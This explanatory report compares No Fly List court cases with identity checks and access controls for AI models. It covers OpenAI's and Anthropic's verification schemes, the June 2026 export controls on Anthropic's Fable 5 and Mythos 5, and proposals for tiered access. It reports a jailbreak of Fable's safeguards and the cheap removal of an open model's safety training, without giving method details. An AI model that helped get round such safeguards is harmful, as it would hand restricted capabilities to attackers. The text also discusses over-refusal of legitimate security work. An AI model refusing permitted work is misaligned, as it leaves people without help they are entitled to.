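Section 46110, which sent the last *Latif* plaintiffs to an appeals court, covers TSA's orders but not the Threat Screening Center's decisions. Challenges to the Center's decisions normally start in a district court, and many travellers have complaints about both a TSA order and a Center decision.

Khalid wanted a district court to take him off the wider watchlist while the appeals court considered his place on the No Fly List. In *Khalid v. Blanche* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled against him by two votes to one, on the same day it upheld his flight ban. If a district judge removed him from the watchlist, he would automatically come off the No Fly List too, which the majority thought would cancel the TSA order.

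The majority accepted that the listing probably harmed Khalid in other ways, such as searches at land borders and delays to his wife's visa. But it held that it could not review the center's watchlist decision. Judge Cornelia Pillard pointed out in dissent that this left no court able to hear the claim for now. She thought a district judge could issue an order to the center even if doing so left the TSA order with no practical effect.

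The majority and Pillard agreed that Khalid could still bring a new case in a district court, because each of the center's regular reviews produces a new decision that replaces the TSA order. This applies only if he does not go through DHS TRIP again and receive another TSA order. The official complaints programme can thus delay a person's access to a court. The campaign group Papers, Please! (2026) objects to section 46110 itself, because appeals courts rely on a record that TSA has selected and no witness faces questioning.

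Halil Demir's case raised the same problem for people who can fly. Demir, a US citizen, runs the Zakat Foundation of America, an aid organisation. He has had extra airport searches since 2016, although the government has cleared him to attend some of its events. He complained to DHS TRIP five times and got a standard letter that did not say whether he was listed. His name then appeared on a copy of the Selectee List that a hacker had taken from an airline.

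In *Demir v. Mullin* (August 2026), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, divided Demir's case between two courts. A district court will consider whether he belongs on the lists, because the Threat Screening Center alone controls the Selectee List. His complaint that DHS TRIP is unfair must start in an appeals court, because earlier rulings treat TSA's regulations as "orders".

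A separate opinion criticised those rulings because the transport code and the general law on federal agencies both distinguish orders from regulations. It added that a court would need evidence about how DHS TRIP works and why it needs secrecy, but the file may contain little beyond the short letters to Demir. District courts are better equipped to gather such evidence.

As of August 2026, Demir had the right to argue in a district court that he should not be on either list, but no court had ruled that officials must tell him whether he is. None of the lawsuits below ended with a court ordering the government to take someone off the watchlist. Several plaintiffs could fly again because the government chose to remove them from the No Fly List.

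| Case | Question | Result | What the plaintiff obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Elhady v. Kable* (2019, 2021) | Do searches and delays trigger a right to fair procedure? | Yes in the district court; no on appeal | Nothing |
| *Mohamed v. Holder* (2014, 2017) | Does secrecy end a challenge to the procedure? | No, but the revised procedure was adequate | No court remedy; he flew home soon after suing |
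| *Tanzin v. Tanvir* (2020, 2024) | Can victims of religious coercion get money from agents? | Yes in principle; these agents had immunity | No money; all three men could fly again by June 2015 |
| *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) | Does removal from the No Fly List end a lawsuit? | Not without adequate assurance against relisting | The right to continue his case; already off the list |
| *Moharam v. TSA* (2025) | Does removal end a challenge to a TSA order alone? | Yes | No court remedy; the government had removed him |
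| *Long v. Bondi* (2025) | Can a person sue over past No Fly listing and lost work credentials? | Yes | The right to continue his case; off the No Fly List since 2020 |
| *Khalid v. TSA* (2026) | Can a flight ban rest on evidence that only judges see? | Yes | Nothing; still on the No Fly List |
| *Khalid v. Blanche* (2026) | Can a district court review a watchlist entry while a TSA No Fly order stands? | No | Nothing, though he may sue again |
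| *Demir v. Mullin* (2026) | Which court hears a challenge to the Selectee List? | A district court for the listing; an appeals court for DHS TRIP | The right to challenge his listing |

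## Who must already prove their identity to use powerful AI models?

Most people can use an AI chatbot without proving who they are. Since April 2025, however, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has asked for identification from customers who want to use some of its models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, began asking some of its users for it a year later. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two models away from foreigners, and the company could not tell which of its users were foreign.

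### OpenAI's checks on developers

OpenAI began its identity checks with developers who use its API to build its models into their own software. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes how an organisation could unlock advanced models by having someone show a government ID from a country OpenAI supports. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which presumably makes it harder for a banned customer to keep returning under new names.

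OpenAI has since tightened its identity checks. *API Organization Verification* limits each person to verifying one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify more may be blocked. Applicants photograph an original, unexpired ID and may also have to take a selfie. OpenAI rejects scans, student cards and driving licences stored on a phone. Some products also require a check on the business, which may include tax records and "compliance or risk screening". Applicants who fail keep the access they already had.

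### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's stricter scheme is for cybersecurity work. A request to find weak points in code may come from the code's owner, who wants to fix them, or from someone planning a break-in, and both may use the same words. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and monitors use for suspicious activity, but these precautions also obstruct honest security work. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 5, 2026), OpenAI announced a pilot that would relax some of these precautions for people it had vetted.

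That April, OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) gives know-your-customer (KYC) checks as an example of the clear, objective criteria the company wanted to use to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access". These checks are a fairly objective way to establish who someone is, but they do not show what that person will do with the model. OpenAI therefore also considers the intended use, the risk and other "trust signals", and has not published how much each one counts.

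The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue makes some general models less likely to refuse defensive tasks, such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for authorised attacks on a system, which companies commission to test their defences. Only organisations can apply for Red. An individual who wants Blue has to meet several requirements, which OpenAI listed in November 2026:

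- be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan;
- switch on Advanced Account Security, which replaces passwords with more secure ways of signing in;
- register a physical security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone;
- pass an identity check;
- wait for OpenAI's decision, since "Approval is not automatic."

OpenAI's identity check for trusted cyber access covers a government ID, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI first told existing members to have a security key by September 1, 2026, then moved the deadline to October 1.

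The ID check connects a real person to the account when they apply, and the key makes it hard for a thief to use the account afterwards. Airports have a similar problem, because someone else might try to travel on a cleared passenger's booking. An approved member can still lend both the key and the account to a friend.

### Anthropic's selective checks

Anthropic asks for identification only in certain cases. Its *Identity verification on Claude* mentions attempts to use particular capabilities, "routine platform integrity checks", and other safety or legal measures. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company that OpenAI also uses, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, and says it does not train its models on them.

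Anthropic may still ban an account that has passed the identity check if it repeatedly breaks the usage rules, comes from an unsupported country, or belongs to someone under 18. The owner can then log in and submit an appeal form to the company's safeguards team.

OpenAI's organisation verification and Daybreak are approval lists. Anthropic's ordinary service works more like a ban list, and an ID check makes it harder for a banned user to return under a false name. But both companies use both methods. OpenAI also deactivates accounts and has a separate appeal route for their owners, and Anthropic has released its least restricted models only to chosen partners.

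| Scheme | Type | What the user must provide | What a refused user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's organisation verification (April 2025) | Approval list for certain models and features | Physical government ID, perhaps a selfie, and business records for some products | Keep existing access; retry or appeal only if OpenAI offers it |
| Daybreak Blue for individuals (February 2026, under its earlier name) | Approval list for fewer refusals on security work | Government ID, paid plan and security key | Keep using ChatGPT; try again only if OpenAI offers it |
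| Anthropic's identity checks (April 2026) | Checks on selected users, alongside account bans | Physical government ID, perhaps a selfie | Make several attempts, then contact Anthropic; appeal if banned |

*Sources: OpenAI; Anthropic.*

### Passing the document check and still being refused

Persona's check can establish who an applicant is, but OpenAI separately decides whether that person is eligible. Some applicants report passing the identity check and then being found ineligible without learning why.

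One security researcher applied for Trusted Access as an individual and described the result on OpenAI's user forum, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. Persona accepted the researcher's documents, but OpenAI's site then reported that either it could not verify the researcher's identity or the account was ineligible, two problems with different remedies. A staff member replied that OpenAI could not override or explain the result, and that the programme did not allow retries or appeals. The researcher suspected a bug, because the site kept offering another attempt and a colleague had passed after trying several devices. Anthropic's equivalent programme had approved the researcher instantly.

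Other complaints on the forum follow a similar pattern:

- In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a user reported that Persona had accepted their documents in August 2025 but that OpenAI still refused them access.
- A developer in *Requesting Staff Assistance* had used a Taiwanese identity card. The card was in Chinese and the account in English, so the system reported a mismatch and would not let the developer try again with a passport.
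- In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April could not meet the new security rules with a work email address. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal one. The member opened a new account, passed the document check again, and was then ineligible.

OpenAI had given no reason in the last case, but its limit of one verified account per person might explain it. If so, the member broke that limit by following OpenAI's advice on how to meet another rule.

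In August 2026 several approved members lost access at once. OpenAI apologised, saying it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. One member wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that support staff had advised reapplying, and that the new application had failed. The staff then said they could not restore the old approval. OpenAI has not explained the issue, so it is unclear whether it had approved these people by mistake or removed people who qualified.

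An error rate can't be calculated from these individual reports. People who get through on the first try have little reason to post about it, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for some of the refusals. OpenAI has not published the number of applicants or an independent review of its refusals.

OpenAI has slightly relaxed its rules on retries for Daybreak. In August it allowed no retries or appeals. By November applicants could try again if the site offered the option, but support staff still could not override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. When members lose access because of their plan or security settings, OpenAI tells them which requirement they no longer meet, so they can fix it and reapply. An applicant who fails for an undisclosed reason is closer to a traveller with a standard DHS TRIP letter, who does not know what to correct.

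### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days to review their most capable models before release, and it expressly creates no licensing requirement.

A week later Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending their own systems. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

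At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign national" meant anyone who was not a citizen or lawful resident. The department also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

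The order took effect immediately. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

Anthropic's existing identity checks would not have helped much to tell Americans from foreigners. Most users had probably never gone through one, and the company accepts driving licences, which US states also issue to foreigners and which usually don't show citizenship. A rule aimed at foreigners therefore cut off Americans too. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer took to be a response to the order.

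### The government's reasons

The Commerce letter cited national security without giving details, so the fullest explanations came from officials' statements to the press and online. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls when Amodei refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)).

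An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that, according to administration officials, Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos through Fable. If that was right, the government had a strong reason to act quickly, because anyone could have obtained abilities that Anthropic had reserved for chosen partners, and withdrawing the model later would not have undone an attack.

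The government also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). China could have used the model or tried to copy it through distillation, which means training another model on large numbers of its answers.

### Anthropic's objections

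Anthropic complied but disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no company could make its safeguards perfect, and that requiring every company to do so would essentially stop all releases of advanced models.

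The company wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it named the models, so others could try to repeat the tests. The government has not published its evidence, and outsiders cannot check the claim about Mythos's full abilities.

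Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the fix inconvenienced users even if the original problem was small.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic was willing to fix Fable. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. This is compatible with part of Sacks's account, since Anthropic evidently did not withdraw the model when officials asked.

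Nationality was a poor way to sort users if the main worry was the jailbreak, because an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. Sorting by nationality made more sense as a response to the fear of Chinese access, but an order covering Canadians and Anthropic's own engineers was very broad even for that purpose. Commerce may have chosen nationality because export law was the tool it had.

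### Was using the model an export?

Just Security noted that Commerce had fairly regularly used similar letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to HSF Kramer, this was the first time the government had used export controls to limit foreign access to an advanced AI model.

The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that the law allowed it. The letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from all countries. Export law does treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But Fable's users only receive answers to their requests, never the model's weights, which are the numbers that make it work. Commerce had also previously classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

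Commerce could respond that distillation lets a foreign laboratory extract much of the technology from a model's answers alone. The essay rejects this argument because the rules let companies give finished software to foreigners in the United States, even though a determined engineer can sometimes work out the underlying code. The comparison is reasonable but not decisive, since distillation might be much easier than reverse engineering.

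On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked the Commerce Department for its criteria and evidence, and asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026)). Five days later Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued the government.

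### From an official approval list to full release

Access came back in stages. In a letter on June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions named in an annex, including major companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Everyone else still needed a licence, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

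The annex was a government approval list, though it named organisations rather than individuals. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners. So for a few days the government had a say in who could use both companies' newest models, although its own executive order had ruled out licensing.

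On June 30 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 was again available to some US organisations, and Anthropic said it was still working with the government to add other partners in the US and abroad.

At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result an uneasy truce and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to avoid a fight.

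The controls lasted 18 days, far less than the years that people on the No Fly List spent in court. A Commerce spokesman called the speed a success. But Anthropic could get its engineers into daily talks with the White House, which an ordinary user who had lost access could not do.

### What is in force in December 2026?

No publicly known US federal rule requires ordinary users to prove their identity before using an AI model. The companies run their checks under their own terms, and the June executive order remains voluntary.

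The administration finalised the details of that order in August 2026 but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They were still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. That description is partly justified, because a company that declines the voluntary review now knows the government may use export controls against it. However, the order concerns the release of models and does not set up a register of users.

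Congress has considered stronger powers. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft from September would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither appears to have become law, and both target AI models and the companies that make them.

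No government is publicly known to keep a list of individuals banned from using AI, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic compares its customers with the terrorist watchlist. The nearest equivalent is probably the Treasury's sanctions list. American companies generally may not do business with the people on it, whatever the product. Unlike the No Fly List, the sanctions list is public, so people can look up their own names.

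*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the levels of access to AI models, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for people who are refused. At present each company mostly decides these things for itself, so the security researcher whom OpenAI refused could keep working with Claude. A traveller on the No Fly List cannot get around the ban by choosing another airline. If AI companies shared a list, or a government required them all to apply one, people on it could no longer get access by switching companies.

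## Which errors would an identity gate for AI inherit?

A shared list of people banned from powerful AI models would probably repeat most of the No Fly List's errors. Some would differ, because an AI company can see what its users do and can restore their access within minutes. False matches are the easiest to predict, since OpenAI already compares users' names with government lists.

### OpenAI's name screening

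OpenAI does this through Persona, the vendor that also checks its users' documents. Persona's undated marketing case study, *OpenAI automatically screens millions of users globally each month with zero friction*, describes screening against sanctions lists in 225 countries and territories. Each check takes 18 milliseconds.

In February 2026, three researchers found readable code for Persona's website on a test server. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the code showed Persona can run 269 checks, including comparing faces with watchlists. Public records also showed that a server named "openai-watchlistdb" had been running since November 2023, well over a year before OpenAI began asking developers for identification.

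Neither discovery shows which checks OpenAI uses. In *Post-incident review*, Persona's director of security, Harris (2026), accepted that exposing the code was a mistake, but wrote that it contained no customer data and that every visitor's browser downloads the same code in a less readable form. One of the researchers, celeste (2026), published an email exchange with Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, in *the watchers, pt. 2*.

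Song wrote that OpenAI's service compares only names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions and warning lists. He said it does not compare faces, look for politicians or keep any data. Celeste could not verify this from outside. Song's account fits the case study, but the case study also comes from Persona. OpenAI did not answer The Blaze's request for comment for *Gamers REVOLT over age-verify scheme subjecting users to 'suspicious entity detection'* (2026). Nothing in the exchange suggests that OpenAI has the terrorist watchlist.

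Song also said that across Persona's customers, more than 99 percent of possible matches with its watchlists and lists of politically prominent people are false. Twenty entries cause over 40 percent of the false matches, presumably because many people have names similar to those listed. OpenAI's rate may differ because, according to Song, it does not use the political lists. According to the case study, adjusting the matching rules cut OpenAI's possible matches by 40 percent. That probably spared many innocent users, but Persona did not say how many real matches the change might miss.

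If the Treasury sanctions the wrong person, every company that uses its list may refuse that person. Companies can also make the same false match independently, because those with the same list and similar matching rules will stop the same innocent people. Song acknowledged that people who are falsely matched often have this problem at every organisation they try to join.

TSA's Cleared List prevents such repeats in air travel because one agency does the matching for every airline. AI companies have no equivalent, and if Persona keeps no data, it cannot pass one company's correction to the next. A passport check would settle many cases by proving the user's date of birth, provided the list has the right date for the person it names.

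AI companies too could use the terrorist watchlist if the government let them. The private bodies that already have access are supposed to have a connection to criminal justice, but an AI company would not obviously have one.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a billion people use AI models and 1,000 of them should be stopped. An identity gate catches 900 of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. If the company refuses everyone the gate flags, about 1 million innocent people lose access along with the 900.

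As at the airport, the main problem is that very few of the people screened are dangerous. Human review would help, but at ten minutes a case, reviewing a million people would take more than 80 full-time staff a year. Even if reviewers cleared 99 percent of the innocent people and none of the dangerous ones, about 10,000 people would still be wrongly refused, or 11 for every correct refusal.

Now suppose the company leaves ordinary use open and requires approval only for one hazardous capability, such as detailed help with dangerous viruses. Of the 100,000 people who apply, 100 are dangerous. The table shows the results with the same error rates and with stricter vetting that catches 95 percent of dangerous applicants but wrongly refuses 5 percent of the others.

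| | Ban list for all users | Approval list, same error rates | Approval list, stricter vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1 billion | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Dangerous people among them | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Correct refusals | 900 | 90 | 95 |
| Wrong refusals | About 1 million | About 100 | About 5,000 |
| Share of refusals that are right | 0.09% | 47% | 1.9% |
| Dangerous people admitted | 100 | 10 | 5 |

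The approval list does better with the same error rates because dangerous people are more common among the applicants, at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million. This assumption is plausible because most people have no use for the capability, but someone planning an attack with a virus might. If the other 900 dangerous people never apply, they don't get the capability either.

Stricter vetting loses most of this accuracy, but it is more realistic, because a company deciding whom to trust with a hazardous capability has to judge people's work and motives as well as their names. Still, 5,000 wrong refusals are far fewer than a million, and the people refused keep the ordinary service.

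The table leaves out honest people who never apply, perhaps because they have no passport or expect to fail. If 20,000 people with a good use for the capability didn't apply, they would outnumber the wrong refusals in either version of the approval list, and the company would have no record of them.

### Wrongful bans and old records

An AI company that bans a user for misuse has one advantage over a watchlist analyst, because it can read what the user asked, but it often does not know why they asked. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might both ask it. Banning the researcher would be a mistake much like putting Daniel, the invented American, on a watchlist because of his forum question about crossing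 a border.

If the government supplied names without reasons, the company, like an airline, could not judge whether a listing was right.

Old records would also cause errors, although some bans could end automatically. Anthropic bans users under 18, for instance, so it could lift a 17-year-old's ban on their 18th birthday. Other reasons for denying access stop applying as technology advances. A company might refuse someone a capability that anyone can download a year later, and nobody would notice that the refusal was out of date unless the company reviewed its old decisions.

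Approvals can also go out of date. A bank's security analyst might keep special access after the bank dismisses her. Regular renewal would catch this, but every renewal is another chance to refuse someone by mistake.

An identity gate for AI should mostly avoid one aviation failure, the use of outdated lists. Faisal Shahzad boarded his flight in 2010 because the airline was using an old copy of the No Fly List. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can apply a change to every user at once and can cut someone off in the middle of a conversation. The problem would return if many companies kept separate copies of a shared list.

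### Who loses when a company refuses someone?

Watchlists grow partly because officials expect more blame for leaving out an attacker than for listing a harmless person. An AI company has a reason to resist this pressure, because it may lose a customer each time it wrongly refuses someone. Jake Brill, a product lead at OpenAI, said in Persona's case study that minimising false positives was "really critical".

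That restraint is probably much weaker for hazardous capabilities. A biologist who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, while a company blamed for helping with an attack could lose far more. A government list would weaken it further, since the officials who chose the names would not lose the customers and the company could say it was only doing what the government required.

### New uses for the same checks

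Once a company has verified its users, screening them for something else may take little more than a change of settings and an approval. Song told Gioino that the 269 checks are options for Persona's clients, and that no client necessarily needs them all. He told celeste that clients switch the checks on and off themselves, although Persona's compliance staff must first approve many of the more sensitive ones.

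The effects of an AI ban could also spread in a way that those of a flight ban did not. The terrorist watchlist came to affect passports and jobs because officials sent it to more agencies. A ban from AI models could become harsher even if the list stayed the same, because people are using the models for more kinds of work. An accountant who loses access to a chatbot today may be mildly annoyed, but if her firm's software later depends on the same company's models, the ban could stop her from doing her job.

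### Missed threats

An AI company's identity check can be accurate about the account holder without identifying the person typing. At the airport, an officer compares the traveller with a document shortly before the flight, but an AI company may check a document once and then provide the service for years. During that time, a friend or colleague can use the account, and a business account may have hundreds of users.

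Companies can also have several identities. In the summer of 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three Chinese parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of links to China's military. The sales were legal, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, because US controls depend on named entities and places, and Singapore is not a restricted place.

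OpenAI and Google confirmed these sales, which may not have involved any mistaken identity. OpenAI said it deliberately allows some Chinese-owned companies to use its services in places where it can watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it told the newspaper. Checking who owns each customer would reveal the link to a listed parent, but would block a sale only if the law or the seller's policy also required a refusal. Being on the 1260H list does not by itself bar a company from buying AI software.

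Anthropic refuses Chinese companies and the foreign businesses they own, which shuts out Singaporean engineers at those businesses who have nothing to do with any army. An identity gate that applied the Pentagon's list in the same way would repeat any mistakes in it. Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from that list, calling its designation "arbitrary and capricious".

Anthropic's stricter rule may not have kept Alibaba out either. Anthropic told Congress it believed Alibaba had created about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million interactions with Claude. Alibaba has not commented on the allegation, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*.

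OpenAI suspended Alibaba-affiliated users whom it suspected of copying its models by distillation. It disclosed this after the Financial Times contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. If its suspicion was right, monitoring customers' activity detected copying that knowing their identities had not prevented.

A person refused by every American company can still use a foreign model. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI released models that rival those of American laboratories, according to The Business Times' *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI as China closes gap* (2026). Many Chinese models have open weights, which anyone can download and run.

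A developer cannot monitor or withdraw a downloaded copy of an open model, and the copy's safeguards may not last. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from one open model for under $200. An identity gate is therefore most useful for capabilities that no open model has yet, and open models may gain some of those within months.

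### What should trigger a check?

Most proposals for controlling access to AI call for identification or a review of a user's conduct only in certain circumstances, rather than checking everyone against a ban list.

| Design | What triggers a check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers by capability | Choosing a stronger model | People must identify themselves even for harmless work |
| Approval of organisations | Applying for a restricted model | Independent researchers and small firms may not qualify |
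| Judging use | A suspicious request or pattern of requests | The company has to monitor everyone |
| Credentials for sensitive topics | A request on one of those topics | Monitoring, and exclusion of experts without the right papers |
| Checks on computing power | Buying or renting large amounts of it | Little protection against misuse of existing models |

Toh and Jain's scheme would tier access by capability. People could use deliberately limited models anonymously but would have to register to use more capable ones. Only vetted organisations could use the strongest models, with full logging. Regulators or a standards body would set the tiers.

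The scheme scores each model on capability, autonomy, the area where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. A model goes in the highest tier that any of the four scores indicates, so one mistakenly high score is enough to restrict it. The rules also seem to take the best public models away from individuals, including people who only want help with an essay. As models improve, ordinary work would move into the tiers where users must identify themselves, unless regulators kept raising the boundaries.

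Anthropic gave access to its Mythos model by approving organisations, and institutions in about 15 countries eventually received it, Fortune (2026) reported. There are fewer organisations than individuals, and organisations have contracts, registration records and staff who can answer questions. But approving a bank does not show which of its employees is using the model.

The organisations best able to pass vetting may also need the least help. A small water utility could be an easy target for hackers and still lack the staff to handle a restricted model safely. One solution is to approve a security company to use the model for many such utilities.

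Monitoring what users ask an AI to do can catch a dangerous person whom no government has noticed, much as a metal detector can. It can also work without users' names. But the company must also examine innocent users' conversations, which can include medical questions and business secrets. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that checking each request affects privacy more directly than supervising a model's training.

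Automatic filters make mistakes as well. Wybitul cites one set that wrongly refuses about 0.5 percent of requests, or 5 million in every billion. But a single refused request is much less harmful than a ban, and the user can usually carry on with other work.

**Credentials for sensitive topics.** Wybitul would combine monitoring with identity checks. A user could ask basic biology questions freely, show identification for some laboratory methods, and need a biosafety certificate for the most sensitive topics. An identity check costs less than $2 per person, so checking 100,000 applicants would cost at most $200,000, compared with up to $2 billion for a billion users. Monitoring and judging certificates would add to these costs.

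Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of requests. But biologists would make many of those requests and might be asked for verification every day. Some would have no suitable certificate because their country does not issue one. Wybitul suggests approving these people individually in the meantime. The proposal is also untested, since nobody had shown that filters could sort answers into these risk categories reliably.

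**Checks on computing power.** Other proposals would apply know-your-customer checks to people who buy or rent the computers needed to train advanced models. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed this for cloud providers, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a plan for pausing dangerous training. Such customers are few and run large, long jobs. Ansari notes that the same checks are harder to apply to ordinary use of a model, where software may send huge numbers of small requests.

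### The case for checking identity

An identity check can give people access they would otherwise not have. Wybitul points out that a company can limit verification to requests it would otherwise refuse. Verified users then get an answer, and users who do not want to identify themselves are no worse off. OpenAI's Daybreak programme works partly like this, since members get fewer refusals in security work.

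This matters most in fields such as cybersecurity, because blanket refusals hold back defenders while attackers may turn to a model with fewer safeguards. Some researchers call the alternative "differential access", deliberately giving defenders better tools than attackers can get. The argument fails if the company starts demanding identification for requests it used to answer freely.

Identity checks also make people easier to hold responsible, because a company can trace a harmful request to an account holder. In that respect an identity gate could work better for AI than for aircraft. The risk of being traced does little to deter a hijacker who expects to die, but it might deter someone using AI for fraud or hacking who wants to avoid prison and keep the money.

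Tracing can also lead to the wrong person. If someone has borrowed or stolen an identity, the company's records will point to its real owner. Keeping the documents also creates a risk for every honest user. Gioino reported that in 2025 hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of Discord, a chat service, through one of its contractors. According to Song, OpenAI's policy is to keep identity data held by Persona for up to a year. Deleting it sooner would leave less for thieves to steal, but also less evidence of who was really behind an account.

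## What rights would a person refused access to an AI model have?

When an AI company refuses a customer on its own initiative, she has almost no constitutional rights against it. The US Constitution limits the government, and a private company may usually choose whom it serves. If the government caused the refusal, she has a better case, but she must still show that the Constitution protects access to the model. No court appears to have decided that it does.

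Suppose Maya, an American, tests hospitals' computer networks for weaknesses at their request. Then she loses access to the AI model she uses for this work. Her options depend first on who decided to block her.

### Who made the decision?

Perhaps the company's filters mistook her tests for an attack. She can fill in the company's appeal form, and could in theory sue for breach of contract, but the terms of service usually let the company suspend an account it suspects of misuse. Some laws bar it from refusing her for certain reasons, such as her race. Otherwise it generally owes her no notice, explanation or hearing, even if it has federal contracts and shares the government's worries about hackers. In a 2019 case about public-access television in Manhattan, the Supreme Court held that a private body counts as part of the government only in a few situations, such as when the government compels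 it to do something or acts jointly with it.

If the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut Maya off by name, the government would clearly be responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign for the June 2026 directive, because it covered only foreigners and Anthropic then shut out everyone. Legion, the legal technology company that sued over the directive, argues that Anthropic "took no independent action" and obeyed under threat of enforcement, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The government could answer that it never told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but that answer is weak if Anthropic had no way to tell them from foreigners.

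A Supreme Court ruling from 1980 would help the government more. Officials had decided that a nursing home no longer qualified for public funding, and residents who would have to move demanded a hearing. The Court ruled that they had no right to one, because the government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. Users of a model that the government restricts over a security flaw are in much the same position, but someone the government bars by name is not.

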